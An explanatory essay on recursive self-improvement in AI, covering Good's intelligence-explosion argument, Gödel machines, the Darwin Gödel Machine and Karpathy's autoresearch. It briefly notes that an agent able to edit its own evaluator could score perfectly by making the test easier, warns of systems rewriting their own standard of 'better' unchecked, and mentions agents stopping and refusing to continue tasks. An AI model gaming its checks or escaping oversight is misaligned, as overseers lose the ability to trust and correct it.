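# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and how it differs from brute-force search and tenacity

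## What recursive self-improvement means

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve the means of improving AI systems, so the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next. The simplest case is a language model that helps write the code its makers use to train its successor. If the successor is a better programmer, it can write better training code for the model after that, and so on. The idea dates from the early 1960s, but for most of the time since then no machine could perform even the first step.

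AI models already help build their successors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. That figure covers code of every kind. Anthropic also gives each new model a test more directly related to building AI. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher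 needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. According to Fortune, some AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only full autonomy. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." A middle definition requires only that the gains from one round help produce the next, not that a single program rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. "Improver" here means whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes, whether that is people, a program,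 a model or a mixture. A rising AI share of the work does not establish the loop, because a laboratory could hand all its coding to a model, become faster once, and then see no further gain.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. His first sketch, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), ran through biology: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The version that people still cite comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it has four steps:

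1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", which is still the name for the hypothesis that such improvement would speed up until machines far exceeded human ability.

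The definition in step 1 guarantees only one generation of improvement. Suppose people built the first ultraintelligent machine. It designs better than they do, so it can design a machine better than itself. But a machine designed the second one, so the fact that the second one designs better than people no longer shows that it can improve on itself. For the series to continue, each increase in intelligence must bring a large enough increase in design ability. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

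Chalmers also lists ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. On those numbers the process is recursive and never stops, but the total gain is about a fifth.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, but he doubts their effect would be so strong. He notes that even among people, a modest difference in design ability can separate Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from someone who designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from the history of whole fields in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the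 rest live deeper. New drugs approved in the United States fell from over forty per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The two observations are compatible, since an exceptional researcher may well outperform everyone else even as the remaining problems get harder. Neither settles which effect would be larger if each discovery also made the researcher more capable.

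A more modest version of the argument fits the present better. Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, such as his example of programming, provided that increases in that ability bring proportionate increases in the power to create systems that have it. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with the first. This version doesn't require a machine that outperforms people at everything, or even a general notion of intelligence.

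### The parts of an AI system

I. J. Good imagined one machine designing another. Developers build today's models in stages, and an improver can work on any stage.

Engineers begin with the model's architecture, which is how many layers it has, what each one does and how they connect. The model's weights, the billions of numbers used in its computation, start out random, so the model can't do anything useful until it is trained. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text over a huge collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions a procedure called an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the errors slightly smaller. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The training recipe is the full set of choices about how to train a given architecture: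 the optimizer, the data and its mixture, the schedule and the reinforcement learning.

On its own, a trained model only responds to prompts. To make it work on a task for hours, developers wrap it in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. All of this happens on chips, whose design sets how much computation a given budget buys.

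An improver can change some of these parts much more easily than others. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, which a model can read and edit like any other program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. An improver can also change the data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may come after human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that current models already create or select training data for their successors. They also mention that AI has found improvements to the circuits of production chips, though a new chip takes years to reach a data center. Large changes have been rarest in architecture. Anthropic names only two in AI's recent history: the Transformer, on which all current frontier models run, and the mixture-of-experts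 design, which sends each piece of input through only a few of many specialized sub-networks.

Improvement becomes recursive when the things that improve include the research process itself. Improving one part of an AI system does not always do this. A training recipe that makes a model better at medical advice may leave it no better at AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI agents now speed up training and write faster code for chips, but the research process that yields these gains has not become more efficient.

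### Search, verifiers and understanding

An improver can seldom predict from theory which change will help, so most of the work is trying candidates and keeping the good ones. This process is called search, and a bicycle lock with four number wheels illustrates most of what the term means.

A four-digit lock has ten thousand possible codes. A thief who starts at 0000 and works upward is doing brute-force search, which means trying candidates in bulk with no idea which are promising. If he starts with birth years and 1234 instead, he is doing guided search, because he is using experience of how people choose codes to pick the likely ones. Both methods rely on a verifier, a test of whether a candidate is correct or an improvement. Here the test is whether the shackle opens. At three seconds a try, testing every code takes a little over eight hours, and most thieves would give up long before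 that. Tenacity is continuing to try after failure for longer than a person would.

Someone else might know that the wheels have notches, and that pulling steadily on the shackle makes the right notch catch slightly. She can open the lock in a minute or two, explain why the trick works, and predict which other locks it will open. This is conceptual understanding, which means knowing why something works well enough to explain it, make predictions and apply it to new cases. Research judgment is the separate ability to choose questions, weigh evidence and drop a failing direction, which here would include recognizing that the bicycle isn't worth an afternoon's work.

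Some problems in AI development can be solved largely by trying possibilities one at a time. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and in about two hours it traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Claude could have done this without a deep theory of the failure, although choosing which settings to suspect takes more than brute force. Real systems combine brute-force search, tenacity and understanding, and a good result seldom shows how much each contributed.

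The lock misleads in one respect, because its verifier is instant, needs no resources and is never wrong. An improver that proposes a new training recipe has to train a model to find out whether the recipe is better, and the resulting score may measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for tests with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and call learned or improvised tests "judges"; most writers use the word more loosely. The distinction matters in practice because, in their survey, models that train on their own output improve where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and do worse where it cannot.

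### Three senses of "rapid"

People who predict rapid self-improvement mean different things by it. In the mildest sense, progress is fast but its percentage rate stays constant. Computing power that doubles every two years grows this way, as does money at fixed interest, with a larger amount added each year. In a stronger sense, the percentage rate itself rises, so that one doubling takes two years, the next eighteen months, and the next a year. Thorstad notes that the two are easy to confuse, because growth at a constant percentage rate also curves upward and looks like acceleration to anyone who watches the amounts instead of the rate.

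Progress is explosive when it keeps speeding itself up for long enough to leave human ability far behind. Good wrote in a 1962 footnote that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, describes an extreme version. In its scenario, machines as capable as people design faster computers, run on them, and finish the next design sooner. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky has since marked the essay obsolete, and physical limits would end the doublings anyway.

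Accelerating growth can slow before it becomes explosive. World population grew at an increasing rate for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion. He treats this as a warning against assuming that a trend will continue. Genewein and colleagues, who take the possibility of explosive growth more seriously, agree that friction usually slows such growth long before it approaches infinity, but say that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

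"Recursive" and "rapid" also mean different things. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown quickly for a decade, largely because hardware improved and companies spent more on it, neither of which requires self-improvement. And a recursive loop can slow down, for example if each gain is half the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes AI help that only makes research faster from help that amplifies itself, and places the boundary where a gain in AI research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

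### What is in dispute

Much of the disagreement about self-improvement comes down to three questions, which people often argue about as if they were one.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary in strictness. Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the criteria or the machinery of improvement also change. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. *ReSI* (2026) summarizes a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which requires each version to be better at optimizing the versions that follow. Older definitions are at least as demanding. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky required growth in the capacity to improve, and Jürgen Schmidhuber required a formal proof that each rewrite helps. Claude's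 faster training code already qualifies under a loose definition, but under a strict one it qualifies only if the resulting model is better at making improvements than its predecessor.

An improver with a good verifier and no fatigue can make progress through small steps of trial and error for a long time. But it may reach a point where every small change makes the design worse, even though a much better design exists beyond the reach of small changes. Chalmers thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because a design with an enormous number of adjustable features offers an enormous number of possible ways to improve it. He adds that designers can also "leap" by seeing a favorable region of designs some distance away and going straight there. Opinions differ most on whether tireless search can find such regions or whether that takes understanding.

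Improvement could act first on AI itself, perhaps on the architecture, or on domain science, meaning research on other subjects such as biology, physics or mathematics. The order matters for the loop because a new drug, for example, does not make the next model a better researcher. In 1962 Good expected the machines to turn immediately to the hardest problems of science, with medicine making "giant strides every month". Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to carry over to the other sciences.

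## The view that only a better improver counts

On the strictest definition, a system improves itself recursively only if it gets better at making improvements, not just at other tasks. An optimizing compiler shows why someone might insist on this. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and an optimizing compiler also makes those instructions run faster. A programmer can run one on its own source code and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler translates every program into the same instructions as the old one did, so running it on itself again doesn't make it any faster.

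Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to be a better designer than the one before. If every program that improves a program counted, compilers would have been recursively self-improving for decades, and knowing that a system was recursively self-improving wouldn't help us predict what happens in the next round.

### Seed AI

The strict view took shape in the early 2000s around the idea of a seed AI, a program with enough general intelligence to understand its own design and rebuild it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divides a self-improving process into an improver and a "content base", the stock of things the improver works on. In human culture, new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so the content base has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky still calls culture only weakly self-improving, because the brains that acquire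 the knowledge have stayed essentially the same. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the content base would also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no existing process that worked this way.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach that standard in stages. At first it has a few rigid routines, like the compiler's, and stops when they find nothing more to fix. Next it can search, and extra computing power sometimes yields extra improvements, but he describes this as "an exponential investment for a linear improvement". Later it programs well enough that it can always find many small improvements, though only its human programmers can make changes large enough to open up new kinds of design. In the last stage, the AI's own changes sometimes make it smart enough to see possibilities it could not see before.

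Only the last stage is recursive in the strict sense. Anthropic's account of its own work seems closest to the stage before it. Claude writes most of the code, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same account still describes choosing which problems matter as the bottleneck, so people are still involved.

The 2002 paper is more cautious than its reputation might suggest. If an AI has rewritten one of its components and later becomes more intelligent, it may be able to write a still better version. Yudkowsky says this second round need not lead to a third. If the AI is responsible for only a few small components, the effect will be small compared with its programmers' work. He calls recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

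By December 2008 he was making a bolder claim. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. The reasoning is that a feedback loop needs very fine tuning to do anything in between. That seems right for a program that needs only its own code, but it is less convincing for an AI that has to wait for training runs and new chips, because those delays can limit its pace however clever it becomes.

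### Twenty rounds with a fixed and a growing improver

Suppose two improvers each raise a model's score by 10 points in the first round. One never changes, so it adds 10 points every round. The other becomes 10% better at making improvements each round, so it adds 11 points in the second round, 12.1 in the third, and so on.

| Round | Fixed improver, total points gained | Growing improver, gain in that round | Growing improver, total points gained |
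|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 14.6 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 23.6 | 159.4 |
| 15 | 150 | 38.0 | 317.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 61.2 | 572.7 |

After three rounds the totals are 30 and 33.1, a gap that ordinary benchmark noise could hide. After twenty rounds, the growing improver has gained almost three times as much in total and is adding six times as much per round. The best reason to care about the distinction is that two systems that look alike today can end up far apart if only one has an improver that is itself getting better.

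The two would also be hard to tell apart from their scores alone. Suppose the problems get harder, so that each point takes 15% more work than in the previous round. The growing improver now gains about 135 points in twenty rounds, and its gains shrink from 10 points a round to about 4. Its scores look like those of a process that is slowing down, although the improver keeps getting better. A fixed improver facing the same problems would gain only 72 points.

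The opposite mistake, treating growing gains as proof that the improver has become better, is just as easy to make. If the fixed improver gets 10% more computing power each round, and this makes each gain 10% larger, it will match the growing improver's 573 points without becoming any better at making improvements.

So an accelerating or flattening curve does not prove whether the improver has improved. A better test is to put the old improver back, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the progress is lost.

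### The Gödel machine

The purest form of the strict view is the Gödel machine, a design that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous theorems rely on mathematical statements that refer to themselves. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says the design formalizes, in a sense, Good's informal remarks of 1965.

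A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which takes actions and collects rewards. The other is a proof searcher. It works from a list of axioms that describe how the hardware behaves, how the environment may respond, how much each reward is worth, and what every line of the machine's own software does, including the proof searcher. From these axioms it looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof of one particular theorem:

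*expected future reward if the machine makes this rewrite now > expected future reward if it leaves the software as it is*

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of waiting, includes every better rewrite the search might still find, because a machine that leaves its software alone keeps searching. A rewrite that beats waiting therefore also beats holding out for any of those. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good only because it hasn't examined the alternatives. That would remove the problem of small steps leading to a dead end, at least within the limits of what the machine can prove from its axioms.

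The left-hand side makes the design recursive. Reward here means the total over the rest of the machine's life, so it depends on every later rewrite the new software makes. A change that raised today's performance but damaged the proof searcher would usually fail the test. One theorem covers improving, improving the improver, and every level above that. Schmidhuber describes these levels as collapsing into one.

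Some of these proofs can be simple. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one routine in the proof searcher. The machine can justify this rewrite without calculating its expected lifetime reward. It only has to prove that the benefit outweighs the time the rewrite takes, which is very short compared with the machine's lifetime.

### Why nobody has built a full one

Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine therefore has to pass over some changes that would have worked. Schmidhuber accepts this but replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists.

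Time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the available time. With ten possible instructions, each additional instruction cuts the share by a factor of ten. A program twenty instructions long would get one step in every hundred billion billion, or about one every three thousand years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The method is still optimal in the computer scientist's sense, because the delay is a constant factor that does not grow as the problems get harder. The machine could in principle escape the delay by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find the proof for that rewrite using the slow searcher.

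Another difficulty, probably the worst for modern AI, is choosing the axioms. To prove that a new training recipe will produce a better model, the machine would need axioms that imply how a network with billions of weights will behave, and how the people using it will behave. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability, so that the machine can prove statements about expected reward. This is sound in principle, but someone still has to list the possible environments, and the proof is only as reliable as that list.

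His remark about people also proves less than he wants it to. Developers routinely adopt changes without first proving a theorem about them. They adopted the Transformer because models built with it did better in tests.

### From proof to testing

Later systems kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proof. *Self-Taught Optimizer*, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, is a clear example. It begins with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

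That score comes close to measuring what counts under the strict view. The improver became better at improving when the language model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. The loop was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the language model, which the loop could not change. Zelikman and colleagues said that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

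*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to a complete coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent's task is to rewrite its own scaffold. The system keeps an archive of every working version, beginning with a simple one, and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Versions with high scores are more likely picks, as are versions with few offspring, but any version in the archive may get a turn.
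2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a change to the parent's design.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that change, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The Darwinian part is the archive, which keeps mediocre versions available because one of their descendants may turn out well. A system that kept only the best version so far would lose any design that had to get worse before it got better. The archive makes the system less limited by small steps, but it doesn't provide the Gödel machine's guarantee, since nothing ensures that the archive contains a version that leads to a better design or that the system will pick it.

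Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had improved their own tools for editing files and their handling of long inputs, and had added a step to review proposed solutions.

These scores alone don't show that the improver improved, for the reasons given in the twenty-round example. The ablations, which are repeat runs with one part of the system removed, are more informative. In one, the original agent made all the edits, however good its descendants became. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system.

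The run with the original agent tests what happens when the old improver is put back. Progress fell, so the later agents were better at making improvements, and by that measure the Darwin Gödel Machine passes the strict test at least once. But the result does not show that each gain led to a larger one, and a benchmark capped at 100% would be a poor way to test for that.

### What stayed fixed

Every agent in the archive called the same language model. A new scaffold could help the model find the right file or check its work, but it couldn't change the model's weights. Better tools can probably improve one model's performance only so far, and once the agents reached that limit, further edits to the scaffold would help little.

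The benchmark stayed fixed too. *Darwin Godel Machine* treats self-improvement as a coding task, so a version that solves more programming problems should also be better at editing itself. This is Chalmers's proportionality thesis on a small scale, and the run with the original agent gives it some support. The connection would be weaker for a system that had to invent a training method, because that takes more than fixing software bugs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, see this as a general limit and describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as tethered to outside benchmarks and to standards that people designed.

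People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not edit them. *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves letting agents edit these rules for future work, and several later systems have begun to loosen the constraints. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how productive a whole branch of the family tree will be. It favors a parent whose descendants do well over one that only scores well itself, so it selects more directly for the ability to improve. People still chose that rule, but it is a better rule on the strict view.

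Hyperagents goes further because it can modify both the agent that performs tasks and the agent that proposes modifications (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, 2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with gains across several domains. Another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents for limited periods at a time.

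Even on the strict view, making more of the loop editable is not necessarily progress, because an agent that can rewrite its own test can get a perfect score by making the test easier. The Gödel machine avoided this problem because it could change its goals only after proving that the change was good by its existing goals. Systems that rely on testing lack this protection, so researchers have a good reason to make the evaluator editable last.

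### Where the 2026 definitions draw the line

The older definitions require the improver to get better. Several from 2026 use other criteria, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

Zhou and colleagues give one of the least demanding definitions. It requires a system to modify itself, keep the change, and use the new version both for its tasks and for further modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly meets this definition. A system that kept modifying itself in this way would also meet it, even if the changes made it no better at modifying itself.

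*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of change. A model that corrects a draft and then forgets the correction has improved locally. An agent that saves a useful procedure for next week has adapted persistently. Recursive development begins when a system modifies the procedures that generate, test or accept its future updates. This distinction is useful for coding agents, because higher scores after a rewrite do not show which kind of change took place. Gong and colleagues say of one such agent that the answer depends on how the rewrite affects later updates. But their paper is about safety, and their definition doesn't require a change to be an improvement. A system that made its update procedure worse would still count as recursive under their definition, but not under Yudkowsky's.

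Chen and colleagues sort systems by what each one improves and who checks the result. A system may improve its behavior in use, its trained weights, the evaluator that judges it, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, people may audit the outcomes of an automatic test, or nobody may check at all. Only about one in nine of the papers they surveyed concerns the research process. There are few closed loops of any kind, and they think the most consequential case is a system that rewrites its own standard of "better" with nobody checking.

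The grid shows where people are still involved, but it is less useful for deciding whether self-improvement is recursive in the strict sense, as Chen and colleagues more or less admit. If one system improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, the grid records three separate entries but not that each step made the next one possible, and the strict view is about that dependence. Chen and colleagues also mention the reverse case, a form of "scientific amnesia" in which behavior improves from one research campaign to the next while no knowledge of method accumulates.

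The words "weak" and "strong" also cause confusion, because at least three people have used them for different distinctions. Yudkowsky's usage depends on whether the improver becomes more intelligent. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys self-improving programs and their computational limits. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lowest level of his scheme is for programs that alter their code without getting better, such as computer viruses that disguise themselves. Above that, weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current language models and agents at the weak level, and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

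Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, uses the terms differently. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for laying more track. Strong recursion requires a technology that can independently plan and carry out the development of its successor, which he thinks has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost no evidence of strong recursion, since people probably still specify most of the work.

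Ball's distinction is mainly about autonomy, so it doesn't always match the strict view. Suppose people stay in charge of a laboratory, but every model they build makes the laboratory better at building the next one. Ball would call that weak recursion, although the capacity to improve is growing. If an AI designed its successor with no human help, he would call that strong recursion, even if each generation brought half the gain of the last. His distinction is more useful for deciding who should control AI development. Whether the improver is getting better matters more for predicting how fast AI will improve, and Ball himself says that weak recursion could produce very rapid progress.

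### What counts as the "self"

All these definitions assume that we know which system is improving. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that we do and asks what the "self" is. A language model does not contain everything it would need to improve itself. Something has to supply a signal about what counts as better, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. On his account, each case of self-improvement consists of an automatic substitute for human judgment on a particular task. A test suite may work well for code, but that doesn't mean the same model can judge equally well whether a research question is worth asking.

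Salvaggio adds that a swarm of agents is less varied than it looks, because its members are copies with the same training. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with the sound getting louder and carrying less information. He cites as evidence an experiment in which agents doing open-ended AI research failed to recognize that an approach had become fruitless.

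The comparison seems too strong for systems with a reliable outside test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child had to solve programming problems that the agents had not written, so an archive full of confident nonsense would have scored badly. His objection is stronger for research without such a test, where agents with the same blind spots may approve one another's mistakes.

The usual reply to his main question is that the argument doesn't require a single self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, describes a mixed loop of people and machines. At an AI company, researchers choose a direction, a model writes the code, automated tests reject the failures, and the company trains a new model on what it has learned. The improver is the whole arrangement, which can get better at its work even though no part of it rewrites itself.

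This reply is right, I think most people on either side would agree, but it has a cost for the strict view.

Yudkowsky could call human culture weakly self-improving only because he counted the brain alone as the improver. People also think with writing, mathematics and computers. If those count as part of the improver, science has been improving the improver for centuries, and the computer industry has done so for decades by using each generation of computers to design the next. Yudkowsky would answer that changing the brain's own machinery is a different and more powerful kind of feedback. That may be true, but it is a claim about the size of the effect, which the definition alone cannot establish.

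A wide boundary also makes the strict test harder to run. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the test meant repeating an experiment with the original agent put back in. A company would have to make some of its teams work with last year's models, give them the same budget and computing power as everyone else, and compare the results. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to tell whether a laboratory had become faster because of better models or because of more chips and staff.

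The strict view also does not show that a fixed improver is harmless or slow. In the twenty-round example, the fixed improver still gained 200 points, and a machine that works day and night could finish twenty rounds very quickly. In autoresearch, an AI agent repeatedly edits training code and keeps the changes that score better. It does not need to become a better researcher to do this.

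## The view that persistent search is enough

Proponents of persistent search argue that repeated trials, with a good verifier and enough computing power, will improve AI whether or not anyone understands why the changes work. Biological evolution supports this view, since it produced eyes without any understanding of optics. But evolution ran for hundreds of millions of years across a whole planet, so the argument rests mostly on results from AI.

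### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computing power have been the most effective by a large margin. He argues that a research project usually has a fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a cruder program that can use the extra power outperforms the one with built-in knowledge.

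Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* retells the classic case of chess, where brute-force search on specialized hardware beat programs that relied on knowledge of the game. *The Bitter Lesson* describes the same pattern across the field, in which built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning.

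If that is true of chess, it may also be true of AI research. Researchers rely on theory and taste partly because they can run only so many experiments, and both would matter less if they could run almost as many as they liked. Sutton's essay makes a narrower claim about what people should build into AI systems, and it treats learning as equal to search. A trained network may well contain a good deal of understanding that nobody put there by hand. So the essay is good evidence against hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence that a system can do without understanding.

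### Agents that don't give up

Until recently, searching through possible changes to training code required a person to write each one, and people get bored. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described in January 2026 how coding agents had changed this. "They never get tired, they never get demoralized, they just keep going," he says in a passage that *LLM Coding Notes* reposts, adding that they keep trying things long after a person would have given up. After watching an agent struggle for half an hour and then succeed, he came to see stamina as a core bottleneck in knowledge work.

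Karpathy was less impressed by the quality of the code. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his complaint that agents write a thousand lines where a hundred would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asks.

In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have worked since. He credits higher quality and long-term coherence as well as tenacity. Tenacity alone can't explain the change, because programs that retry forever are among the oldest in computing, and retrying only helps if some of the attempts are good.

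Agents also differ in how persistent they are. Prime Intellect, an AI company, released the logs of about 10,000 runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped and refused to carry on by itself. OpenAI's Codex never stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings.

### Autoresearch, step by step

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which is about as pure a test of persistent search as anyone could ask for. An agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model, and it works like this:

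1. A person writes a page of instructions in plain English about what to explore, then leaves.
2. The agent edits a single file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may change anything in that file. A separate file prepares the data and does the scoring, and the agent may not touch it.
3. The edited code trains a model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.
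5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version.
6. The agent starts again, at a rate of about twelve experiments an hour.

According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, the model and its training process fit into 630 lines of code. The fixed time limit makes models of different sizes easier to compare. A larger model may learn more from each sentence, but it gets through fewer sentences in five minutes, so adding size helps only if the first effect outweighs the second.

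Karpathy ran a version of this for about two days on a 12-layer model. The agent tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them, or one in 35, lowered the error. At that rate, a person testing three ideas a day would wait almost twelve days for each success.

He then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers. As gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) points out, tricks that work on a small model often fail on a larger one, but these carried over, and their benefits added up. The time a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 11%. If all 20 changes had contributed equally, each would have saved about 0.6%, and few researchers would sit through 34 failures for a gain that small.

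Some of the finds were oversights in the original code. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. A group of weights called value embeddings also lacked regularization, which keeps weights from growing too large.

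adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes another session, which lasted ten and a half hours and improved the score by 2.8%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. That makes sense in a five-minute run, because smaller batches allow more adjustments. The agent also added a ninth layer, changed how the model represents the position of each word, and found the value embeddings problem, which skilled people had missed for months.

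Some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and adlrocha quotes Karpathy as saying, "These things are fragile." The 11% gain looks more solid. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the public record for this training code, lists seven identical runs of the old recipe, which averaged 0.2571 on a combined score from 22 tests. Five identical runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690, higher than the best of the old seven, although each new run trained on about 8% less data relative to its model's size.

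More hardware makes the search faster, as Sutton would expect. daily.dev's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* summarizes an experiment in which an agent with 16 GPUs ran about 910 trials in eight hours. An agent with one GPU tends to try one change at a time and build on whatever works, but this one could test whole grids of combinations, and it found that making the model wider helped more than all its other tuning put together. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) calculated that the 16 GPUs reached the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time, which makes each GPU only half as efficient. Anyone with plenty of GPUs might accept that loss of efficiency for the extra speed.

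### Is it only automated tuning?

Critics soon said that Karpathy had reinvented an old idea. Researchers have long used programs to choose hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, batch size or number of layers. AutoML, which Kahn says Google and Microsoft had already used for years, automates that search and parts of model design. One Hacker News commenter argued that a standard tuning method would have found the vast majority of autoresearch's changes much faster if someone had first listed the settings to vary.

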